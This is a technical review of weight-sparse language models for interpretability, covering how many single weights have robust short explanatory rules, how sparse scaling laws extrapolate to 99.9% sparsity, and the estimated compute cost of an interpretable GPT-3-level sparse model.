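Recovery and inverse are nearly the same measurement. If removing the weight at one token changed only the prediction made there, the two scores would always add up to 1. Attention can carry the effect to later tokens, so the sum varies a little, but published pairs stay close to 1, such as 0.79 and 0.19 (0.98) or 0.34 and 0.65 (0.99). The inverse score therefore does little to prevent overly broad rules. The coverage cap is the main safeguard against them, but it is loose, allowing a rule to cover up to half of all tokens.

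A bigger problem is that both scores compare the rule with the weight's net effect. A weight might lower the loss by 500 nats in some places and raise it by 400 in others, for a net reduction of 100. A rule that covers half of the reduction and none of the increase would have a recovery of 2.5, so it would pass easily despite missing most of the weight's effect.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat recoveries above 1 as unreliable results from weights with tiny effects. But one of their strongest examples, a weight that matters at the word "as", has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. This weight apparently makes predictions slightly worse at other tokens, which its rule does not cover.

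### Results in four models

The study covers two sparse models and two dense ones. One sparse model is OpenAI's, and about 99% of its weights are zero. It is probably the older model with the string-closing circuit, since the study also examines that circuit's neurons. The other sparse model is one of Drori's SimpleStories models, and about 98% of its weights are zero. The study compares it with a dense model trained on the same stories. The other dense model is Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters and was trained on a broad mix of text.

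A rule can fit one piece of text by luck, so the researchers split each model's test text into 12 slices. They wrote and chose rules on one slice, checked them on another, and scored them on the remaining ten. A weight counts toward the robust rate in the last column if its average score over those ten slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above the level expected of a weight with no real rule.

| Model | Same slice | One new slice | Robust, ten new slices |
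|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The rates are shares of the nonzero MLP weights that the researchers sampled. Stricter testing widened the gap between sparse and dense models. The sparse SimpleStories model's rate was about twice the dense model's on one new slice and about six times the dense model's on the robust measure.

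Scores in the dense models depended more on which text the researchers used. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m, a dense model.

Two higher ranges have also been reported. The workshop version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new slice. The abstract of the July paper gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three columns and may be left over from another round of analysis. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they exclude most of the lucky passes.

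Some of the drop from 35.3% to 15.0% in the OpenAI model may come from differences in the kinds of weights sampled rather than from stricter testing. If the published margins are ordinary sampling errors, the first figure is based on about 150 weights and the second on about 440.

### Weights with large and small effects

Removing a single weight raises the loss by more than 0.001 nats per token for some weights and by less than 0.000001 for others, which is too small to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 nats have a robust rule. The dense SimpleStories model has very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia sample has none.

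Part of the sparse models' advantage may therefore be that their weights are easier to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models stay ahead when weights with similar effects are compared, but hardly any dense weights have effects at the top of the range. Still, a model that works through many tiny effects is harder to read, so the difference in effect size is not just a flaw in the test.

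Dense weights may also be hard to describe with short rules because they do several unrelated things. In their dense one-layer model, Turner, Wu and Batson found that a single connection typically improves predictions on some tokens and worsens them on others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* estimates that only about 48% of the connections improve predictions on average. These connections are products of several weight matrices, so they are not the same units as the weights in the July study, but individual dense weights could easily behave similarly.

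### What the rules look like

Most rules depend only on whether the current token is on a short list, and few depend on tokens more than two or three positions away. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for those weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which the label "number detector" would not capture.

A neuron in the sparse SimpleStories model shows more of what single weights can add. Going by its activations, it detects speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero inputs, of which only 20 have effects above the noise:

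- Six raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered".
- Three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed".
- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops.
- Three have narrower roles, such as responding to "as".

The evidence for some of these labels is weaker than it looks. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, far below the threshold, but the researchers kept the label because it fits the labels of the neighbouring weights.

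They also tested the two neurons in the string-closing circuit, which was the easiest circuit to read by hand. One neuron responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes. Most of the reported input weights score above 0.9, but one scores 0.34 and another 0, so even in this circuit some connections have no good short rule.

Another weight in that circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, which means restoring the weight where the rule held was much worse than leaving it out. A quotation mark can open or close a string, and the token alone doesn't show which. When rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83.

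### How much of the model this explains

About 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model have no robust rule. If the model has 118 million parameters, 1% of them nonzero, and its other weights behave like the MLP weights in the sample, around a million weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zeros when they write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. In a model that is 99% zeros, 99% of the parameters count as explained before anyone tests a weight, and the robust rules raise that to only 99.15%.

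The true share of weights with a simple role could be higher, because the rules are short tests on nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this word refers to a person". The result also depends on which language model writes the rules. The researchers tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o as well as Gemini 3 Flash, and the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more rules. The four models whose weights were tested ranked in the same order regardless of the rule writer, but the 15% figure partly reflects the rule writer's ability, and newer models may find more rules.

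Researchers could measure how much the unexplained weights matter together by deleting every weight without a rule from a sparse model and measuring the change in loss. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the least effective 70% of the connections in their one-layer model, which raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Deleting the unexplained weights would probably raise it more, since about three-quarters of even the high-impact weights have no robust rule.

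Even a perfect rule identifies only where a weight matters, not what it does there. The rule for the `import` and `from` weight does not predict which next tokens become more likely. In the speech-verb neuron, the rules for "said" and "thought" are both lists of verbs, and only the signs of the weights show that one raises the activation and the other lowers it. A reader would then still have to work out how the weights combine. *Sparse but Not Simpler* gives some reason for caution about that step, because pruning a trained image model made its weights divide more cleanly into groups but did not make its neurons or circuits simpler.

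### What the comparison supports

The study is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, and it does not depend on the pruning that Drori criticized. Changing one weight leaves the rest of the model running almost normally, so it is much less likely to introduce the distortions that pruning can cause. However, a weight will seem not to matter in this test if another part of the model can make up for it.

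The dense SimpleStories model probably differs from the sparse one in width as well as sparsity. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the two as having the same architecture, but the only dense model that Drori lists has 128 channels, while the model closest to 98% sparsity has 1,024. The Hugging Face page for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, which appears to be a retrained copy of that sparse model, also lists a partner whose label indicates 128 channels. The paper's table of losses includes only the sparse models, so it doesn't show whether the dense one predicts equally well.

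For the OpenAI model, the researchers used public Python code because the training text is not available. The model's loss on that code was 2.34 nats, while the models in OpenAI's main chart had losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 nats on text like their training data. The loss may be higher because real code is harder to predict, but the rules could also describe how the model behaves on somewhat unfamiliar text.

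These results don't show how the share of readable weights changes with model size. The two sparse models differ in training data, number of layers, width and sparsity, and any of these could explain the gap between their rates of 15.0% and 9.6%. Python may also suit the test better than stories do, because much of its structure depends on a few fixed keywords.

OpenAI has released the models behind its frontier chart, which vary in both width and L0, so a better test is already possible. Someone could run the same procedure on all of them with one rule writer and one set of texts. If the robust rate rose with width at a fixed L0, that would be evidence, independent of circuit size, that wider sparse models are more legible.

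## What scaling laws say about loss at high sparsity

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use these laws to plan large dense models from small experiments. A law that held for models with 99.9% of their weights set to zero would predict how much that sparsity raises loss, and how much extra width would make up for it, before anyone trained the model. Gao and colleagues did not fit a formula to the frontier they measured. Existing sparse scaling laws come from research on cheaper models with far fewer zeros, or from models with a different kind of sparsity.

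### A law for weight sparsity

In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023), Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues fitted the earliest law relating loss to weight sparsity in transformers. They trained 112 image classifiers and 48 versions of T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in web text. The T5 models had between 1.3 million and 85 million nonzero weights, and 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of their weights were zero. Each sparse model started dense, lost its smallest weights between 25% and 75% of the way through training, and then continued at its final sparsity.

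Adding nonzero weights lowered the loss at nearly the same rate at every sparsity. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, sparser models had lower loss, but the gains shrank quickly. More training text helped about equally at every sparsity. The resulting formula is

L = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) × N^(−b_N) + (a_D / D)^b_D + c

where S is the sparsity as a fraction, N is the nonzero count and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. For T5, the formula becomes

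L = (16.8 × (1 − S)^0.722 + 45) × N^(−0.245) + (690 million / D)^0.203 + 0.651

Sparsity affects only the number in the first pair of brackets, which falls from 61.8 for a dense model towards 45 as S approaches 1. The second term shrinks with more text, and the last term is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. These losses are not comparable with OpenAI's because filling in missing words is a different task from predicting the next token of Python, so at most the form of the equation might carry over.

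The researchers also pruned a model with 2.3 billion parameters to 75% sparsity, which left almost seven times as many nonzero weights as in any model used for the fit. The law's prediction was close to the actual loss. This is good evidence that the law extends to larger models at a sparsity it already covers, but it doesn't test the law at higher sparsity.

### What "optimal sparsity" means

Frantar and colleagues define optimal sparsity as the sparsity that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of nonzero weights and a fixed amount of training compute. Current hardware mostly can't skip scattered zeros, so one way to measure compute is to count every weight, including the zeros. A 75% sparse model then uses four times as much compute per token as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, so the same total compute covers a quarter as much text.

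The table applies the T5 formula to 85 million nonzero weights and a budget that would train a dense model on 65 billion tokens.

| Sparsity | Total parameter count | Tokens the budget allows | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 million | 65 billion | 1.754 |
| 50% | 170 million | 32.5 billion | 1.738 |
| 75% | 340 million | 16.3 billion | 1.762 |
| 99.9% | 85 billion | 65 million | 2.78 |

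The optimal sparsity is about 44%. Beyond that, having less training text hurts the model more than the extra width helps. The last row is far outside the range the researchers trained, but it shows why someone who wanted an efficient model would not choose 99.9%.

Longer training raises the optimal sparsity, because additional text helps less and less. Training length is usually measured against the Chinchilla amount, which gives a dense model the lowest loss for its training compute. For T5, 50% sparsity becomes optimal at about 70 times that amount, or at less than 3 times if the hardware could skip every zero. By the formula above, 99.9% sparsity would become optimal only if the budget in the table grew more than a trillionfold. OpenAI's sparsest models are therefore well past the optimum for loss, and the only reason to train models this sparse is that they are easier to read.

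### Carrying the formula to 99.9%

Setting training cost aside, the same formula shows how large a dense model would have to be to match a sparse one trained on the same text. One nonzero weight in a sparse model is worth

((a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) / (a_S + c_S))^(−1/b_N)

weights in a dense model. For T5 this comes to 1.59 at 50% sparsity, 2.16 at 75% and 2.63 at 87.5%. The next table extends it to OpenAI's range for a model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, one of the values of L0 in OpenAI's main chart.

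| Sparsity | Total parameter count | Part of the loss that depends on size (nats) | Dense model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 million | 1.52 | 3.7 million |
| 87.5% (the highest in the fit) | 30 million | 1.20 | 9.7 million |
| 99% | 370 million | 1.12 | 12.8 million |
| 99.9% | 3.7 billion | 1.11 | 13.4 million |

The formula predicts effects in the same direction as the OpenAI results, but it predicts almost no benefit from extra width at high sparsity. Going from 370 million weight positions to 3.7 billion lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats. Even at infinite width, each nonzero weight would be worth only 3.65 dense weights.

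The one rough check on this extrapolation is how much more compute a sparse model needs than a dense model that performs equally well. At 99.9% sparsity, one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and the model performs like a dense model with 3.6 weights for every nonzero weight in the sparse one. The sparse model is therefore about 280 times as large, and it needs about 280 times as much compute if zeros are processed like other weights. Gao and colleagues put the figure for their models at 100 to 1,000. The agreement is encouraging, but that range is wide, and the same calculation gives only 29 at 99% sparsity.

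The ceiling of 3.65 is less certain than the measured values because it depends on how the curve bends beyond the last tested point. Three successive halvings of the share of nonzero weights raised the worth of each one by 0.59, 0.57 and 0.47 dense weights. If every further halving also added 0.47, a nonzero weight would be worth 5.9 dense ones at 99.9% sparsity. The true value could also be lower than the formula predicts. Frantar and colleagues occasionally saw the loss get slightly worse in runs with 1 weight in 64 left, which their formula cannot represent. They attributed this to imperfect pruning and optimization.

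A newer law does allow for such a turn. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained language models that were sparse from the first step, with up to 93.75% zeros. At a fixed nonzero count, the loss fell mildly as sparsity rose, then levelled off or crept up. In their formula, sparsity multiplies the size term by

(1 − S)^(−0.0097) − 0.273 × S^0.847

which reaches its minimum of about 0.77 near 96% sparsity. A nonzero weight is then worth about 2.2 dense ones, falling to 2.0 at 99.9%. The researchers think the gains ran out because their training text was limited, so a very wide model had too little to learn from. When they refitted the law with each sparsity level left out in turn, its shape was least certain near the two ends of the range.

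According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), later work by Frantar and others didn't use a curve, but fitted a separate efficiency factor for each form of compressed training. Each factor describes a sparsity level that has already been tested, so this approach can't predict the effect of an untested level.

### Restricting where the zeros go

Frantar and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations for why width helps: each neuron has fewer connections, and the nonzero weights can be placed more freely. They kept sparsity at 75% but required the nonzero weights to follow a pattern that some hardware can process faster, such as exactly 1 in every group of 4.

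| Rule at 75% sparsity | Bits of choice per nonzero weight | Worth of one nonzero weight, in dense weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every 4 | 2.0 | 1.62 |
| 2 in every 8 | 2.4 | 1.81 |
| Anywhere in the matrix | 3.2 | 2.16 |

The average number of connections per neuron is the same in all three rows, but the benefit of sparsity nearly halves under the strictest rule. Being free to choose where the connections go therefore seems to account for much of the improvement in loss, as the bit-counting argument suggests. The evidence is modest, since the researchers used fewer runs to fit the patterned models, and the ordering is less consistent at 50% sparsity. It also covers only loss, so it doesn't show which explanation accounts for smaller circuits.

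### Counting the average size during training

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, proposed a simpler law with no separate term for sparsity. It is the ordinary dense formula, except that the size is the average number of weights in use over the whole of training:

L = A / N̄^α + B / D^β + E

N̄ is that average, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. In a dense model, N̄ is the model's size.

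The argument for using the average number of weights is that, over a short stretch of training, the loss falls nearly in proportion to the computation spent, and the computation per token is proportional to the number of weights in use. The total improvement over all the stretches is then proportional to the average number of weights. The argument leaves out the jump in loss after each round of pruning, because the models in these experiments recovered from it.

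Jin and colleagues fitted the law to 30 runs, with models that started with 58 million to 468 million parameters and ended with 0% to 80% of their weights at zero. Its predictions missed the actual loss by 0.016 nats on average. The errors were largest at 60% sparsity (0.03 nats) and smallest for dense models (0.007 nats).

They also tested the idea on a larger pair of models. The sparse model started with 1.14 billion parameters and ended at 50% sparsity, while the dense model's size was fixed at the sparse model's average over training. The dense model finished with 1.34 times as many weights, but the two had almost the same loss. On five standard tests of reasoning and language, the sparse model averaged 42.42% accuracy and the dense model 42.45%. Equal loss therefore seems to mean roughly equal ability at moderate sparsity, which is useful because the OpenAI study measured no such benchmarks.

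### The law applied to OpenAI's schedule

On OpenAI's usual linear schedule, L0 reaches its final share r of all the weights halfway through training. If T is the total parameter count, the first half averages (1 + r)T/2 nonzero weights and the second half rT. The average over the whole run is

N̄ = ½ × (1 + r)T/2 + ½ × rT = 0.25T + 0.75rT

The average is 25.75% of T when 1% of weights are left at the end, and 25.08% when 0.1% are left. Removing nine-tenths of the remaining weights therefore lowers the average by only 2.6%. If the size exponent α is about 0.245, as in the T5 formula, the part of the loss that depends on size rises by less than 1%.

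That would mean extreme sparsity has almost no effect on loss, whereas Gao and colleagues found that lowering L0 at a fixed total parameter count clearly worsens it. The T5 formula, extrapolated equally far beyond its range, predicts that the same tenfold cut would raise the size term by 74%.

The law has other consequences that are just as implausible. A model with 0.1% of its weights left would match a dense model a quarter of its total size, so it would need only about four times the dense model's compute. Gao and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 times. For their largest and sparsest models, they used a slower decline, over 80% of training, which raises the average to 0.4T + 0.6rT. The law would then predict that a model with 0.1% of its weights left beats one of the same total size with 1% left on the usual schedule, because its average is more than 50% larger.

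The average parameter count includes weights that are removed before training ends. This made little difference in the runs that Jin and colleagues fitted. Even at 80% sparsity, the average was only about twice the final count, and the final model could apparently still retain most of what the larger one had learned. On OpenAI's schedule, the average is 26 times the final count at 99% sparsity and 251 times at 99.9%. The fit does not show that removing so many weights would leave the loss unchanged.

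The law also applies only to well-chosen schedules. Jin and colleagues tried more than 80 configurations and fitted the law to runs that spent about 25% of their compute on dense training, 50% on pruning and 25% on recovery. Staying dense for half of the run raised the average parameter count but made the final loss worse, especially at high sparsity, because it left too little time to recover. In an extreme case, a model that stayed dense until the last step and then lost 99.9% of its weights would have a very high average but predict terribly.

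The training methods also differ in which weights receive gradient updates. Jin and colleagues count a weight as active while it receives updates, and their pruned weights receive none. In OpenAI's training, zeroed weights still receive updates, so all the weights would count as active throughout, and the law would predict no penalty for sparsity.

The best learning rate follows a different rule in each study. Jin and colleagues found that the rate for a dense model also suited their sparse ones, though they tried only three widely spaced values. Wu and colleagues had to raise the rate in proportion to 1/(1 − S), or eightfold at 87.5% sparsity. At 99.9% sparsity, their rule would mean a thousandfold increase, while OpenAI's would mean an increase of about 32-fold. A scaling law fitted to models trained with one of these recipes may not describe models trained with another.

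The three scaling laws for weight sparsity agree closely at the sparsity levels researchers tested but diverge widely at the levels OpenAI uses. The table gives the number of dense weights equivalent to one nonzero weight.

| Sparsity | Frantar and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 26 |
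| 99.9% (extrapolated) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 251 |

The last two figures for Jin and colleagues assume OpenAI's usual schedule. We evidently can't infer much about a formula's accuracy at 99.9% sparsity from a good fit at 80%, since formulas that nearly agree at 80% can differ a hundredfold at 99.9%.

### Trading active neurons for width

Researchers have fitted scaling laws at higher levels of other kinds of sparsity. For example, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reaches 98.1% sparsity in mixture-of-experts models. The activation-sparse models in *Sparse Transformer* are more relevant here because their designers wanted interpretable neurons.

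These are five-layer models with 256 residual channels, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 256 × M neurons, and only the K most active ones pass on their output for a given token. The 35 models combine seven widths, from M = 1 to M = 64, with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. With its constant filled in, their law is

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

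In the paper's main example, K falls from 64 to 8. This multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3.2%. To cancel it, M has to grow by a factor of

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3

A model with M = 4, for example, has 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer, of which 64 (6%) can be active. Widening each layer to about 2,300 neurons would keep the predicted loss the same with only 8 (0.3%) active. The exponents are uncertain, so the required widening factor could plausibly be from about 2 to 3.

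That example starts from a model that is already sparse, and the paper's comparison with a dense model is less favourable. The researchers' preferred sparse model (M = 32, K = 8) has about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so going from dense to eight active neurons took eight times the width.

The formula also predicts small differences only roughly. For M = 32 and K = 8 it predicts a loss of 1.441 nats, but the measured loss was 1.466. The error of 0.025 is larger than the predicted effect of halving K, about 0.015. All the models share one random seed, so it is unknown how much of the scatter is due to chance. Unlike the laws for weight sparsity, this formula has no minimum loss, so it predicts that enough width would drive the loss to zero. That can't happen, because text is partly unpredictable.

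It is unclear how the seven dense models entered the fit. The formula needs a value of K for each model, and a dense model has none. The paper does not say whether the researchers used the total number of neurons or the number that are typically active, and the two choices would give different exponents. They may also have left the dense models out of part of the analysis. To show that M and K act almost independently, the paper breaks the table of losses into components, whose sizes imply that the squared losses add up to about 63. The squares of the formula's predicted losses for the 28 sparse models already add up to about that much, and seven dense models would add roughly another 14.

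At the largest width (M = 64, K = 8), 22.9% of neurons were dead, meaning that they fired on fewer than one token in a million, even though the researchers kept reinitializing inactive neurons during training. With M = 32, the share was 3.5%, which is why they chose that model for closer study. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also have many dead neurons, so extra width may be hard to use fully with either kind of sparsity.

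### How readable the neurons were

To test whether the neurons had identifiable meanings, the researchers picked 100 at random from a model and showed GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated each one most. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Active at once | Passages sorted correctly |
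|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The sparse model's score exceeds the 50% expected from guessing by about three and a half times as much as that of the dense model with the same loss. Width alone explains little of this difference, since the dense model of equal width does only slightly better than the narrower dense models.

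However, the researchers scored only one sparse model for readability, so the 35 runs show how loss changes with M and K but not how readability changes. Someone choosing between a model with K = 8 and one with K = 64 would need to know whether the second is nearly as readable or much less so.

Small sets of neurons could also reproduce individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 MLP neurons set to zero, it kept about 95% of that probability, and removing only those 11 left about 20%. Over 16 prompts, the median circuit that kept 95% of the original probability had 12 neurons, although one prompt needed more than 50. For "mirror", three neurons were enough, but removing them left 90% of the original probability, so other neurons could evidently support the same prediction.

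A 12-neuron circuit here is not comparable with OpenAI's circuits because it explains one prediction on one prompt and leaves the attention layers whole, and each neuron still takes input from all 256 residual channels.

### Equal loss with unequal legibility

In all of these laws except the one based on average size, extra places for weights or neurons offset part of the increase in loss from sparsity. Because the laws predict only loss, they can't show how much easier a model becomes to read. Models with the same loss can differ greatly in legibility. For example, OpenAI's matched sparse and dense models differed 16-fold in circuit size, and the activation-sparse model's neurons were much easier to label than those of the dense model with the same loss.

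A law of legibility would need its own measurements, such as circuit sizes for many models pruned with equal effort. The simplest version might be

circuit size = k × L0^p × T^(−q)

where T is again the total parameter count and k, p and q are constants to fit. The OpenAI results imply that p and q are both positive, since circuits grew with L0 and shrank with width. Their relative size matters more for larger models. If L0 doubles each time T quadruples, which keeps the number of connections per neuron constant, each step multiplies circuit size by 2^p / 4^q, so circuits would shrink only if q were more than half of p. If q were smaller, they would grow with every step, even though widening at a fixed L0 still made them smaller.

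Researchers could estimate p and q now from the models OpenAI released. They would have to check that the exponents reflect the models rather than the pruning search, for instance by repeating the fit with a different kind of ablation. The result would still cover only simple tasks and models with at most about 15 million nonzero weights.

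## What a sparse model with the ability of GPT-3 would cost

Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's sparse models, describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and don't expect their method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. They aim for a sparse model about as capable as GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, but which people could understand completely.

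### Why they chose GPT-3 as the goal

Although GPT-3 is old, nobody can fully explain how it writes passable prose or picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. When they announced the paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that fully interpreting even a model at this level could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

They also hope to find circuit motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in many circuits. The variable-type circuit contains a plausible example, in which one attention head copies a name onto a later token and another uses the name to find that token again. If dense models use the same motifs, researchers could identify them in a sparse model and then look for them in a dense one. OpenAI plans to list the motifs behind more complex reasoning for this purpose.

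There is still only weak evidence that motifs carry over between sparse and dense models. Both kinds of model have trouble with mostly the same tokens, and both fail on long nested lists, but their mechanisms could differ.

In an *MIT Technology Review* article published the day the work was released (excerpted in mishka_discord, 2025), Gao said that a fully interpretable GPT-3 might be possible within a few years. Elisenda Grigsby, a mathematician at Boston College who was not involved in the work, doubted that the technique would scale to larger models with harder and more varied tasks.

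Three weeks later, in a personal essay titled *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Gao described a nearer goal, an interpretable GPT-1, which would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1 has about 117 million weights. Under the T5 scaling law, a model with 99.9% of its weights at zero would need about 32 million nonzero weights to match GPT-1, about twice the largest L0 in OpenAI's main chart. Gao gives no dates and acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

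One commenter on the essay thought that it is. A capable model absorbs much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of that in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. Another commenter wanted researchers to understand one-layer models fully before moving on to two layers and then four.

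One of the OpenAI researchers doubts that a readable GPT-3 would also reveal how to train better models much more cheaply, as some people hope it would. The researcher expects the same effort to improve efficiency far more if it were spent on ordinary research.

### Why zeros still cost time

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Most of the extra compute goes to multiplying by zeros. The T5 law gives a multiplier of about 280 for a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

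Graphics processors (GPUs) can't easily skip the zeros because they get most of their speed from tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion.

Tensor cores work on tiles of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a weight tile of that size has about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries. With the nonzero weights scattered at random, practically no tile is empty, so the chip has to process every tile. Smaller tiles would be empty more often, but the chip would reuse each number it loads fewer times.

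The H100's ordinary cores can pick out individual weights, at about a sixteenth of the speed. On those figures alone, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the team found it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

The H100's tensor cores can also skip zeros if at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the team usually got a smaller speedup.

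Training takes additional compute and memory because it keeps gradients and running averages for the zero weights, includes a long dense phase and leaves some neurons dead. Finding the largest weights and activations at each step also takes significant time, because the standard software sorts them.

The program can solve the sorting problem by guessing a cut-off, counting how many values exceed it, and adjusting the guess until the count is right. The team found that this gave large speedups.

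### What better software could recover

Faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a GPU, would help most with running a trained model. If skipping zeros breaks even with processing every weight when 1% of the weights are nonzero, each nonzero weight takes as long on the ordinary cores as 100 weights take on the tensor cores. A model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero would then run about ten times faster than it does now, and a 280-fold cost gap would shrink to about 28-fold. The gain would be smaller if the break-even point is well below 1%.

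Training would gain much less. For each weight matrix, a training step has to compute the layer's output, pass gradients back to the layer's inputs, and compute a gradient for the weights. Sparse kernels can speed up the first two operations, because both multiply by the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, so it would take as long as before. If the three operations now take equal time and the first two become ten times faster, the step would take 40% as long.

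Even that saving applies only once the share of nonzero weights falls to 1%, because the tensor cores are faster until then. On OpenAI's usual schedule, this takes the first 49.5% of training, so sparse kernels would shorten the whole run by only about 30%. On the slower schedule for the largest and sparsest models, they would shorten it by about 12%.

Larger savings would require changes to the training method. One option is to remove most weights in the first few steps, which gave the team a similar final loss. Most of the weight gradient is also wasted, because the program discards all but the largest weights after each update. However, it can't identify the largest weights until it has computed them all. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the selection or spreading the work over many steps.

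AdamW's running averages are harder to shrink. When the team kept them only for the most important weights, the models trained noticeably worse. Simpler optimizers need less memory, and a hybrid could keep full averages for some weights and a compressed version for the rest.

Reviving dead neurons may not be enough either. *Sparse Transformer* regularly reinitialized them, but many still stayed dead in its widest models. Letting 16 neurons fire at once instead of 8 reduced the share of dead neurons only from 22.9% to 15.7%.

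Gao and colleagues think these software problems can be solved, but say they are unlikely to scale up drastically without doing so. They made few changes to address the problems because rebuilding their code would have slowed the research. One of the researchers has since called the 100-to-1,000 range quite pessimistic because so few of these changes were made.

They regard it as a fundamental limit that even custom hardware would do fewer useful operations per unit of chip area for sparse models than for dense ones. A chip for dense models can pass each number along a regular grid and reuse it many times, but a chip for scattered weights has to be able to send any number to any arithmetic unit. The wiring for this takes up space that could otherwise hold more units.

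Even with this limit, the 100-fold gap could shrink. If the H100's ordinary cores could process scattered weights at their full speed of 60 trillion operations a second, each nonzero weight would take about 16 times as long to process as a dense one. Under the T5 law, each nonzero weight is worth about 3.6 dense weights, so the sparse model would need about five times as much GPU time as a dense model of equal ability. Current kernels are far from this best case.

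### The estimate

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. This matches a standard rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token:

6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

Multiplying GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ training operations by 100 and by 1,000 gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.1 × 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022 and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Training a sparse GPT-3 would therefore take between about 1.5 times as many operations as GPT-4 and about 60% as many as Grok 4. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's, though developers rarely publish figures.

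Dense models now reach GPT-3's level with much less computation, mainly because of better training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 276 billion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²² operations, less than 4% of GPT-3's total. The model scored about 51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with about 44% for GPT-3. One exam isn't enough to conclude that the models are equal at everything, and training methods have probably improved since 2024, so the operation count is only a rough guide.

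The table applies four multipliers to both starting points. The rows for 10 and 10,000 show the results if the reported range shrinks or grows tenfold. The dollar figures assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Multiplier | GPT-3's original recipe (operations) | Cost | 2024 recipe (operations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | $4 million | 1.1 × 10²³ | $160,000 |
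| 100 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | $44 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | $440 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $16 million |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | $4.4 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $160 million |

With the 2024 recipe, even a 1,000-fold multiplier gives a training run that uses about half as much compute as GPT-4's. A large AI company could easily afford that for research. The dollar figures leave out staff, failed runs and the many smaller experiments needed to find settings that work. Together, these could cost more than the final run.

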